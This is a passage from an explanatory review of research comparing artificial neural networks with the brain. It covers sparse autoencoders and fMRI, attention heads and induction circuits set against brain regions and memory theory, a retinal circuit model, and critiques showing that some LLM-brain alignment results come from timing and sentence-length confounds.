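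The figure of 0.09 also depends on the assumption that the two systems mix their features independently. Liu and colleagues note that vision may be an exception, since cells tuned to the same things, such as faces, appear reliably in different individuals and even different species. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes in several kinds of neural data. These axes were similar across people, across networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The more closely two systems' axes match, the less superposition lowers their score. It is also not settled whether brains use superposition at all, though Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues report some evidence of it in biological recordings.

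### When regression hides a difference

If the visual cortex does favour particular axes, a measure that ignores them can make two systems look too similar. Under regression, for example, networks trained to recognise objects seem to predict the dorsal and lateral pathways about as well as the ventral pathway, although the dorsal pathway guides actions and the lateral pathway processes movement and social information.

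In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) looked for sparse structure in the scans themselves. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of responses as a sum of components. Each component has a strength for every picture and a weight for every voxel, and neither can be negative. The version they used also favours sparse solutions. They extracted 20 components from each pathway in four people and repeated the process 50 times because the results vary between runs.

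The ventral pathway had components for faces, bodies, scenes, food and text, while the lateral pathway had components for group interactions, implied motion and hand actions, among others. To check these interpretations, the researchers asked people online to rate how prominent each category was in the pictures. The ratings correlated with component strength at 0.80 for faces but only 0.44 for text.

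They then built a similarity measure from the components. Two pictures count as alike if the same component responds most strongly to both, and the measure compares a network with a brain by whether the same pairs of pictures are alike in both. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had these scores:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
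| Sparse components | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Marvi and colleagues found that the sparse measure separates the ventral pathway from the others much more clearly, and that the other networks they tested gave similar results. They conclude that image classifiers and the ventral pathway are tuned along similar axes. But when they matched the components one to one, the similarity was modest in all three pathways, so the clear separation depends partly on how they turned the components into a score.

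The dorsal result may also reflect a poorer decomposition, because the method found only two interpretable components there that were consistent across people. This explanation works less well for the lateral pathway, where the method found five, as many as in the ventral pathway. A network trained on still photographs may lack what the lateral pathway needs to process movement and social scenes.

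### One feature for each voxel

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched network features to voxels without a regression. They trained an SAE on each layer of six image networks. For every voxel, their method, SAE-BrainMap, finds the single feature whose values across thousands of pictures are most similar to the voxel's responses, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity equals the correlation here because they standardised both sets of values first.

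The highest similarity was 0.76, but this was for the best voxel in one person, with matches drawn from all six networks. The best match for each of that person's voxels averaged 0.26, and the average across all eight people was 0.24.

Each SAE had 16 times as many features as the layer had activations, which for a standard vision transformer means 12,288 features per layer and about 147,000 across 12 layers. If none of these features were related to a voxel, the best of them would still typically correlate with it at only about 0.05 over 9,000 pictures, so chance cannot explain an average of 0.24.

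The greater risk is that a feature matches a voxel for the wrong reason. A voxel that responds to people will correlate with any feature that tends to be active when people are in the picture, including features for clothes, chairs and tennis rackets. The best match among thousands of features may correlate only slightly better than the others, and its label would then make the voxel seem more specific than it is. A useful control would be to search an equal number of random directions in the same activations and see how much worse the best matches are.

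Mao and colleagues also compared the features' values before the step that sets negative ones to zero. These values are not sparse, and each is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The method is therefore close to an ordinary encoding model whose weights must come from a fixed list. Single features still did surprisingly well, averaging 0.233 for the transformer version of CLIP, compared with 0.275 for trained regressions.

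The matches also fit what the brain regions do. The researchers looked at the CLIP features that best matched regions known to respond to faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. The pictures that most activated these features showed the same kinds of things.

Mao and colleagues mapped layers to regions by assigning each voxel to the layer that contained its best feature. Early layers mostly matched early visual areas, and later layers matched higher ones. In CLIP and a transformer trained to classify images, the higher areas matched layers 10 and 11 better than the final layer, which may be more specialised for the network's own task. The last layer of SAM, a network that outlines objects, matched early visual cortex and a region that responds to scenes.

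The general order agrees with earlier work, but the figures that Mao and colleagues give for it are hard to interpret. They report "slopes" of 0.87 to 0.94 and take a higher value to mean a more brain-like hierarchy. According to their formula, the slope is the cosine similarity between two lists with one entry per voxel. The first list has a 0 for each early voxel and a 1 for each higher voxel, and the second has the layer assigned to each voxel. This similarity can be high without any hierarchy. If 60% of the voxels were in higher areas and every voxel matched the same layer, the slope would be √0.6, or about 0.77. The details of the maps also vary with the method. For SAM and MAE, two of the networks, the similarity to the maps from an earlier method was only 0.22.

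### Sparse features of the brain itself

Longon and colleagues considered it impractical to train reliable SAEs on the limited fMRI data available. However, in *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on brain scans, adding artificial data to make up for the shortage. For each of 19 visual regions or subregions, the input was the response of all its voxels to one picture. Each SAE feature is a pattern across voxels, and the SAE describes every response as a sum of a few such patterns.

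They compared SAEs with single voxels and with three older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), NMF, and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for patterns whose strengths vary as independently of each other as possible.

With tens of thousands of patterns, nobody could label them all by hand, so Wasserman and colleagues automated the process:

1. They took the patterns whose top pictures looked most alike. One AI model captioned these pictures, and another suggested what they had in common.
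2. They merged the suggestions into a list of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" and "stone building".
3. For every picture, a model that compares images with text picked 300 plausible concepts. A second model then judged each one and rechecked those it had accepted.
4. They scored each pattern on each concept by the share of the pattern's top pictures that carried the label, with a bonus of up to double for rare concepts.

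Sarch, Tarr and colleagues (2023) had already used automated labelling in *Brain Dissection*, but on artificial networks they had trained to predict the scans. *BrainExplore* instead labels patterns in the brain responses.

Using only measured scans, SAEs found a pattern that scored above 0.5 for an average of 104 concepts per person, compared with 42 for single voxels, 20 for PCA, 19 for NMF and 11 for ICA. SAEs produce many more patterns than the older methods, which gives them more chances to succeed. But Wasserman and colleagues chose the best pattern for each concept on one half of the pictures and scored it on the other half, so lucky choices should not inflate the scores.

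However, the scores are based on only the top 0.2% of pictures, which is about 10 in each half of a person's measured data. An ordinary concept needs to appear in six of those 10 to score above 0.5, while a rare concept with the full bonus would need only three.

The advantage of SAEs seems to come more from sparsity than from having more features than voxels. In one test, an SAE with half as many features as voxels and a strong sparsity penalty captured 22% of the concepts. An autoencoder with four times as many features as voxels and no penalty captured 18%. Combining the larger number of features with the strong penalty raised this to 25%. If superposition were the main obstacle, we would expect the number of features to matter more.

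*BrainExplore* also reports about 9,000 interpretable patterns in its main analysis. These cover only about 200 concepts, or dozens of patterns per concept on average. Single voxels alone gave about 6,000 patterns.

### The problem with predicted scans

To get more data, Wasserman and colleagues used a model that predicts a person's brain response to a picture. They ran it on about 120,000 photographs that nobody had seen in the scanner, then used the predictions both to find patterns and to score them. The average number of concepts rose from 104 to 219 for SAEs and from 11 to 207 for ICA.

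Using predicted scans could be circular, because the model predicts brain responses from what an artificial network extracts from the picture. If the network groups surfing pictures together, the predicted scans may do so too, even if the brain does not. The final score is the average of one score from measured scans and one from predicted scans, so a pattern that scores 0.8 on predicted scans and 0.3 on measured scans would still pass.

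To help separate these effects, Wasserman and colleagues found patterns using both kinds of data but scored them on measured scans alone. The table shows the percentage of concepts above 0.5 for the first participant.

| Method | Measured scans only | Both to find patterns, measured to score | Both throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.4 |
| ICA | 0.8 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| PCA | 2.4 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
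| Single voxels | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

Most of the gain for SAEs disappears when the score uses only measured scans. The remaining rise, from 6.2% to 8.2%, is not much larger than the change for single voxels, which involve no training and should not have changed. Noise may explain some of the loss, since measured scans are noisier than predicted ones and cover far fewer pictures. ICA's improvement is too large to dismiss by comparison with single voxels. The predicted scans helped ICA find patterns that also appear in real responses, and it did slightly better than the SAEs on this test.

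The check on measured scans therefore resolves part of the objection by showing that some patterns found with the help of an artificial network describe real brain activity. It can't show that the brain itself divides pictures up in this way, because the division may come from the network.

### Surfing, or the sea?

Many of the labels fit what neuroscientists already knew. A region that responds to bodies and actions had patterns for tennis, jumping and brushing teeth, while one that responds to scenes had patterns for landscapes, kitchens and commercial buildings. The SAE patterns also looked more compact on the cortex than the ICA ones, although the method did not use the voxels' locations.

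Early visual areas yielded very few concepts. With predicted scans included, a single SAE captured about 1% of the concepts in V1 and 14.5% in the body region. An automatic captioner is unlikely to mention the edges that V1 responds to, so the low count there reflects the captions' vocabulary as much as what V1 represents.

The results were fairly consistent between people, but not always specific to a region. The lists of concepts found in the body region overlapped by 84% on average between any two participants. Wasserman and colleagues compared such figures with the overlap between randomly chosen regions. For pairs of people, only two of the nine regions significantly exceeded this baseline, though six did when a concept had to appear in all eight people to count. Many concepts evidently appear in several regions.

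The specific labels are less certain because many of the things they name tend to appear together. In one of the paper's examples, a surfing photograph has the labels "water", "waves", "horizon", "balancing", "legs extended" and about 30 others. A pattern that is strongest for surfing pictures might respond to any of these. *From Activation to Causality* looks for patterns that respond more to a concept than to the things that usually accompany it. It reports that without such a test, a large fraction of the brain locations assigned to concepts would be false positives. Testing the surfing pattern this way would require pictures of waves without surfers and of people balancing on land.

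## Do attention heads and circuits have counterparts in the brain?

Nobody has yet matched an attention head or a circuit in a language model to a specific computation in the human brain. Some heads predict activity in certain brain regions better than other heads do, and one well-understood circuit closely resembles a psychological theory of memory. These comparisons concern how a model computes as well as what it represents, because heads select information and move it between words. The most complete explanation of this kind comes from the retina, a much simpler piece of nervous tissue.

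### What a head adds to a word

An attention head converts the vector at each token into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query $q_i$ at token $i$ with the key $k_j$ at every token $j$ it can see, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values $v_j$:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j \qquad\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

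where $d$ is the number of entries in a query.

In the phrase "hatch the secret plan", for example, the scaled comparisons at "plan" might be 3 for "hatch", 0 for "the", 2 for "secret" and 1 for "plan". The weights would then be 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head would mostly add information from "hatch" to the vector at "plan". Later layers could then use the fact that someone is hatching the plan rather than, say, abandoning it.

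The phrase comes from *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate a head in BERT that links verbs to their direct objects. A head's output is a better candidate for a single step in understanding a sentence than a layer's activations are. It contains only what that head has just brought in from the context, while a layer's activations accumulate everything earlier layers have added.

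### Predicting brain regions from heads

Kumar and colleagues used scans of 63 people who had each listened to about 13 minutes of stories. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers per token. They fitted an encoding model that predicted brain activity from all 144 heads at once, with controls for speech sounds, word rate and silence. They compared ten brain regions, from the early auditory cortex to areas involved in following a narrative.

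Together, the heads' outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the layers' activations. They predicted it better than standard grammatical labels, such as "noun" or "direct object", in nine of the ten regions. On average, head outputs best predicted a given part of the language network at an earlier layer (7.2) than activations did (8.9). We would expect this if activations keep accumulating useful information while heads contribute it at particular steps.

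The researchers then measured how much weight the regression gave each head in each small area of cortex. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variance in these weights. One had a correlation of 0.65 with how far back in the text a head usually attends. In prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas, the regression gave more weight to heads that drew on distant words, sometimes more than 30 tokens back.

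To test whether individual heads mattered, Kumar and colleagues shuffled the regression weights among the heads within each layer. The top two patterns then accounted for 17% of the variance, down from 92%, and the best correlation with look-back distance fell from 0.65 to 0.26. The differences between BERT's heads are therefore reflected in the brain map. The evidence for a link with layer depth is weaker. Layer depth correlated best with the ninth pattern, at 0.45, but the third to ninth patterns together accounted for only about 3% of the variance.

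The mapping between attention heads' look-back distance and brain areas may simply reflect similar timing. A head that averages over dozens of words produces a slowly changing output, and activity in brain areas involved in following a narrative also changes slowly. A regression could therefore match the two even if the brain combined words in a completely different way. One test would be to replace each long-range head with a running average over the same number of words and check whether the mapping remains.

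The researchers also tested whether heads that carry more grammatical information predict brain activity better. For each head, they measured how well its output revealed a grammatical relation, such as a direct object, and how well it predicted activity in each brain region. The two measures tended to rise together in the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, but there was almost no link in the medial prefrontal areas. Broca's area, which many researchers associate with syntax, showed the link for only one type of grammatical relation. With GPT-2, the link was stronger, especially in Broca's area, but differed less between regions. The link disappeared when the researchers shuffled features between heads or used an untrained BERT.

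An attention head that reveals direct objects may also carry a lot of other information, so its correlation with a brain region's activity does not show that the region computes direct objects. Kumar and colleagues found no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas. They write that the head outputs are "not positioned to serve as mechanistic models of cortical language processing".

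*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) scored individual heads in a wider range of models, using brain scans of six people who had read 243 sentences. Removing positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position, lowered the heads' brain scores. In models that process text from left to right, restoring the encodings raised some heads' scores much more than others'.

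That pattern doesn't establish that the brain-like heads are the ones that track word order, because a model trained with positional encodings works badly without them, and almost anything it represents could become less brain-like. Parra also pooled voxels from all the language regions, so the results can't match heads to particular regions. Attention weights alone predicted brain activity much less well than the heads' outputs did, so the match seems to depend much more on the information that heads move than on which words they attend to.

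### Does the model need its brain-like heads?

An attention head's activity could predict brain activity even if the head contributes little to the model's output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a puzzle that both people and language models can solve. People saw seven icons in one of eight abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, and chose the missing eighth icon, which here is B. The researchers recorded the participants' EEG and eye movements. The language models received the same patterns, written as words or symbols.

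The researchers used RSA to give each head a brain score, which measured how closely the differences between its outputs for the eight patterns matched the differences between people's frontal EEG responses. They measured each head's usefulness by activation patching. They scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted the head's output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the correlation between brain score and usefulness averaged only 0.017.

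They then removed heads, starting with those that scored highest on each measure. The table shows the largest average drop in accuracy beyond that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful by patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
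| Most brain-like | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Most focused on repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

One group of heads attended mainly to the symbol that appeared only once, like the B in AAABAAA. People tended to look at the same symbol, and the attention of these "novelty" heads correlated with human gaze in all 17 models. But removing these heads usually did less damage than removing random heads. In five of the eight patterns, the unique symbol is also the correct answer, so people may have looked at it because it was unusual or because they were about to choose it.

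The near-zero correlation probably understates how useful brain-like heads are. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and even if those pairs were independent, about one in seven heads with no relation to the brain would score 0.2 or higher by chance. That much noise in the ranking would hide much of any true relationship between a head's resemblance to the brain and its importance to the model. The ranking still carries some information, because removing the most brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. Pinier and colleagues add that other heads may compensate for missing ones, and that different heads might rank as most brain-like with fMRI or other electrodes. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that a head matters to a model because it resembles the brain.

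### Networks of heads and networks of regions

Neuroscientists also study two kinds of connectivity between brain regions. Structural connectivity describes the nerve fibres between regions, and functional connectivity describes which regions' activity rises and falls together. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to attention heads. Its structural measure uses the model's weights to calculate how strongly one head's output could affect what a later head reads. Its functional measure is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs over a large sample of text.

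They tested the functional measure on 26 heads in GPT-2 known to form a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had used interventions to sort these heads into seven roles. Grouping heads by correlated activity partly recovered the roles, with an agreement of 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the role labels gave about 0.17, and a network with random weights gave 0.05. Heads with the same role therefore tend to be active together, which could help researchers find new circuits.

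In the brain, structural connections partly predict which regions are active together. Li and colleagues found an overall correlation of −0.03 between the corresponding measures in GPT-2, although it reached 0.20 in the middle and late layers. They used no brain recordings and borrowed only the statistical methods from neuroscience, so this result is not evidence of a difference between GPT-2 and the brain. A direct comparison might test whether heads that are active together predict which brain regions are active together.

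### How an induction head works

Circuit analysis describes the steps of a computation more exactly than a head's brain score can. The induction head is a good example because researchers know how it works in small transformers. Given the sequence A B C D and then another A, it makes B the more likely next token. This works even for random tokens that the model has never seen together. A single head can't do it alone, because it has to find a token by what came before it. In one version of the circuit, two heads in different layers work together:

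1. At the first B, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds the information "A came before this" to B's stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head searches for a position with the information "A came before this" and finds the first B.
3. The induction head copies B into the stream at the second A, which raises the probability that the model will predict B.

Another version searches by position. At the second A, the earlier head finds the first A and retrieves its position, which is 1. The induction head then attends to the token at position 2, which is B, and copies it.

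In these descriptions, the match is exact. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can also use approximate matches, giving more weight to earlier passages that more closely resemble the current one. A trained induction head may therefore spread its attention over several possible continuations.

### The resemblance to human recall

The position-based version has a close parallel in the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, the theory of human recall introduced earlier. In the theory, a person studying a list has a mental context that changes a little with every word:

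$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the word contributes, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps its length at 1. Memory links each word to the context just before it. Recalling a word then brings back two cues, the word itself and its old context.

Suppose someone has studied the list A B C D and has just recalled B. With $\beta = 0.7$ and unrelated words, $\rho$ is about 0.71. Ignoring any context left over from before, the cues support the other words in these proportions:

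| Next word | From B itself | From B's old context | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

B joined the context only after it appeared, so B itself helps recall only later words. B's old context is equally similar to the contexts of its neighbours, A and C. Mixing the two makes recall of nearby words on the list more likely, especially the next one. People show both tendencies when they recall lists.

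Ji-An and colleagues showed that the theory's equations can take the form of attention. If $f_i$ is the vector for word $i$, the current word $f_k$ retrieves

$$\sum_{i<k} (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1}$$

This is a sum of past contexts, weighted by how similar each past word is to the current one. The current word acts as the query, the past words as keys, and their contexts as values. A second step of the same form uses the updated context as the query to retrieve a word. The position-based induction circuit has the same two steps but uses position instead of context.

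The correspondence is not exact. The theory uses similarities directly, whereas a transformer turns them into weights that sum to one. The theory also builds its context one word at a time, while a transformer has every position available at once. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build a similar context across tokens, but did not test this.

They tested whether heads in trained models show the same tendencies as people. They gave 12 language models a random sequence twice and measured how each head's attention varied with distance from the current token's earlier occurrence. The theory fitted the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted rates of context change were in a similar range to those for people.

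A good fit does not identify the circuit, though, because the theory can describe the attention curves of heads with different functions well. For example, it also fitted a head that is not an induction head in the usual sense, since it attends to the earlier copy of a token rather than to what followed that copy.

In the ablation mentioned earlier, Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that best fitted the theory. To estimate how much a model learned from context, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing the same number of random heads did. The researchers caution that other heads may have compensated, and that the removed heads may have helped for reasons unrelated to their human-like attention.

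No published study appears to have tested the correspondence against brain recordings, so the link is still only to a cognitive theory and to people's behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues hypothesize that the theory's memory links may lie in the synapses of the hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events.

The closest related work tests a simpler idea. In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) built an interpretable language model that searches the preceding text for exact or approximate matches to the current passage. The same approach improved predictions of fMRI responses by 20%. The improvement could be because similar passages evoke similar brain responses, even if the brain never searches for a match.

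### Finding language units with a brain-imaging test

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for language-selective units in 18 language models with the contrast neuroscientists use to locate the language network in brain scans. They gave each model sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences.

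Ablating these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did. This appears to contrast with Pinier and colleagues' findings, since the same units were both important to the model and relatively brain-like. But the two studies selected different components and used different tasks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by their response to language, not by their similarity to the brain.

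The random-unit control shows that the damage depended on which units the researchers removed, but not that those units are specific to language. Damage to the human language network leaves other kinds of thinking largely intact, and a convincing parallel would need the same result in a model. Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, said in an EPFL article that they had not tested this (Petersen, 2025). The test would be hard to design because a language model has to express every ability in text, whereas someone who has lost language after a stroke can do sums on paper or arrange pictures in order.

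Later work raises doubts about using the method beyond language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applied it to mathematics and to reasoning about other people's thoughts, in 16 models. The researchers ablated the selected units, random units, and the units that responded least. Removing the least responsive units sometimes did more damage than removing the selected ones, and removing units selected for mathematics often harmed social reasoning more than removing units selected for social reasoning. A unit's strong response to a kind of task is therefore not a reliable sign that the model needs that unit for the task.

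The method can also make finer distinctions within language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used it in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* to find the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, drew on overlapping units, and ablation showed that the models used them. Neuroscientists could test whether the same kinds of agreement also produce overlapping responses in the brain. Even if they do, the overlap will not reveal the steps by which either system checks agreement.

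### A worked example from the retina

For the retina, researchers have derived a small circuit from a network that predicts recordings, and they can compare the circuit's parts with cells. Ganglion cells carry the retina's output, and their fibres form the optic nerve. Several kinds of interneuron between the light receptors and the ganglion cells combine and adjust the signals.

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-layer network fitted to recordings of salamander ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. The network predicted the cells' responses almost as accurately as noise allowed. It also reproduced well-known retinal responses to artificial stimuli absent from its training data. For example, when a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash would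 have come.

In an earlier paper, *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) worked out how such a network produces these responses. They used integrated gradients, the attribution method described above, to divide a model ganglion cell's response among the first-layer units. That layer applies the same eight filters at every point in the image, much as the retina repeats each type of cell across its surface. They could therefore add up the attribution scores for each filter, which reduced thousands of units to eight candidate cell types. They then built a much smaller circuit from the types that mattered for a given response.

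For each of the four retinal responses that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, the reduced circuit agreed with earlier findings, and in one case it suggested a new hypothesis about how the cells interact. This hypothesis can be tested because it specifies which kinds of cell excite or inhibit the output and when. Units inside their network also correlated strongly with interneurons that they had recorded separately and had not used to fit it. Few comparisons between language models and human brains include a similar check on the components between input and output.

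The retina is unusually well suited to the method because its signals pass through few layers, mostly in one direction. Researchers can also keep an animal's retina alive in a dish, control exactly what light reaches it, and record from single interneurons as well as from the output. They can then stimulate or silence a cell to test whether it does what the reduced circuit predicts.

The human cortex offers almost none of these advantages. Its areas send signals back and forth, so a language region's input depends on what the rest of the brain is doing as well as on the sentence. Researchers rarely record from single human neurons, and when they do, they usually don't know which other neurons are connected to the ones they recorded. The retinal network also learned from the recordings that researchers use it to explain, and its repeated filters resemble the layout of the tissue. A language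 model learns from text, and nothing in its training requires its heads to divide up the work the way groups of cortical neurons do.

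## Can a model predict the brain without working like it?

Yes. In the brain recordings behind one of the field's most influential results, features that encoded only which sentences came close together in time, and nothing about their words, predicted people's responses at least as well as GPT2-XL did. A model can also score well by using simple properties of the text, such as the number of words in a sentence, or by being right about most sentences but wrong about the few that would show how it differs from the brain. Even a model that was right about every sentence could reach its predictions through different steps from the brain's.

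### Predicting a scan from its neighbours

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) ran the influential 43-model comparison mentioned earlier, in which GPT2-XL came first. They also reported that models better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, and that even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the transformer design may be somewhat brain-like.

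Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The original study had used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random. The training set therefore often contained neighbouring sentences from the same passage as a test sentence, so a regression could exploit the similarity between successive brain responses.

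To find out how much this helps, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains only timing. Each sentence gets its own variable, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. The baseline then blurs these values within each passage, so that adjacent sentences overlap. If the second sentence of a passage is in the test set and the first and third are in the training set, the regression predicts a response somewhere between theirs. If researchers hold out the whole passage (a contiguous split), the test sentences overlap with nothing in the training set and the baseline scores zero.

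With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not significantly outperform this baseline on any of the three datasets. Its scores fell with contiguous splits but stayed significantly above zero.

Shuffling had also changed which models and layers looked best. For people reading short passages, the ranking of GPT2-XL's 48 layers almost reversed between shuffled and contiguous splits, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the researchers summarised each sentence. Early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and intermediate layers did best with contiguous ones. With contiguous splits, the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction disappeared among the 34 models that take context into account, and so did the advantage of models that, like GPT-2, read only from left to right.

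Part of that advantage came from summarising each sentence by the model's activations at the sentence's last token, which was always a full stop. With this method, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than two-way ones such as BERT in 51% of comparisons on the passages, even with contiguous splits. With other ways of summarising sentences, they did so in less than 10% of comparisons.

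### Position and length

Correct splits do not rule out simple explanations. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from position and word rate, which for the passages meant each sentence's place in its passage and its number of words. They also added GloVe, a set of word vectors that are the same in every context. The table shows how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL each baseline could also explain.

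| Recordings | Timing baseline, shuffled splits | Position and word rate, contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | Over 80% | Over 85% (with GloVe) |
| Electrodes, 5 people reading sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Adding GPT2-XL to the second baseline significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in no brain region in the story data. Three other language models gave similar results. In every dataset, position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL. This removes the reason for thinking the transformer design is brain-like before training.

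An earlier critique by some of the same researchers, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, attributed most of the trained models' scores to sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) also found that controls explained the apparent matches between models and brains. Its tests detected matches in the positive controls, where a match should appear.

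However, a baseline that accounts for a match does not necessarily show that the match is false. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A number that goes up with each word will predict that rise, but so will a model that builds up meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that the passages dataset is poorly suited to finding out which properties of language drive the match, because position and length are confounded with both grammar and meaning.

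The baselines may also look a little too good for technical reasons. The regression has to fit 1,600 activations using a few hundred sentences, which puts a large model at a disadvantage against a baseline with only a handful of numbers. In the story data, GPT2-XL explained so little that the percentage is unstable.

### What survived

Models that use context still predicted brain activity better than static word vectors in all three datasets, and GPT2-XL kept a small but significant lead over the second baseline on the passages. The criticism is also limited to these recordings. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets.

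Samuel Nastase, who reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews*, called the correction of the earlier methods "unequivocally correct" but worried that people would use it to dismiss the whole field. He noted that Caucheteux and King had found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in much larger samples, with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG. He also suspected that the choice of voxels favored a simple baseline. The voxels had been selected because they responded more to sentences than to made-up words, and a voxel that responds strongly to every sentence may vary little with what the sentence says. Hadidi and colleagues list the same possibility among their study's limitations.

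Where next-word prediction does correlate with brain alignment, the correlation seems to hold only up to a point. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) reports that it fades once models become more proficient than people. Larger models are also not reliably more brain-like once the comparison controls for the number of features in the regression.

Parra describes a control from one of the passage experiments. Transformers trained on protein sequences did not match the brain, even though they had a similar design to the language models and the same kind of training task. So the match depends on having learned something about language. The models might not need to learn much, though, since static word vectors also come from text. Parra also found that models match the brain less well without positional encodings. Hadidi and colleagues' results suggest a simple explanation for part of this finding.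 Positional encodings can carry information about sentence length, which by itself predicts brain activity in these scans.

### Who did what to whom

A model can also match the brain well on average but fail on the sentences that would show it works differently, and the overall score won't reveal the failure. Suppose a voxel tracks whether an animal or a person is doing the action, which the brain works out from the grammar. A model's feature instead tracks whether the first noun is an animal or a person. The two agree on active sentences like "the dog bit the man" and disagree on passive ones like "the man was bitten by the dog". In a story with 90 active sentences and 10 passive ones, where an animal is the biter in half of each kind, the feature correlates with the voxel at 0.80 overall but at −1 on the passive sentences alone.

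Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote sentences to detect this sort of failure. They made many variants of six base sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added or replaced a word. Others kept the vocabulary but changed who did what, for example by having the director bring the equipment to the cameraman. Thirty people read each of the resulting 108 sentences four times in a 7-tesla scanner and answered occasional questions to check that they were paying attention.

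The researchers used RSA to compare the brain responses with four kinds of model. The first averaged the word vectors, so it ignored word order. The second was a group of five transformers, whose scores they averaged. The third described each sentence as a graph of its participants and their relations. The fourth was a hybrid that kept a separate vector for each role, such as the doer or the recipient.

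Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and the transformers were indistinguishable from the plain average of word vectors. Most pairs differ in vocabulary, so knowing the words is enough. The 918 pairs with largely the same words gave a different picture:

| Model | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
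| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of roles | 0.047 |
| Hybrid of vectors and roles | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that pairs the model treats as more alike tend to produce less similar brain responses. The transformers treated swapped sentences as roughly as similar as sentences with one word changed. The graph and the hybrid placed the swapped sentences further apart, which fitted the brain data better. The researchers registered their predictions for every model except the graph before running the analysis, and the results matched those predictions.

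Working out who did what to whom is a fair test of a language model because it is part of understanding a sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that many complaints about what models fail to understand instead concern abilities that are separate from language in people.

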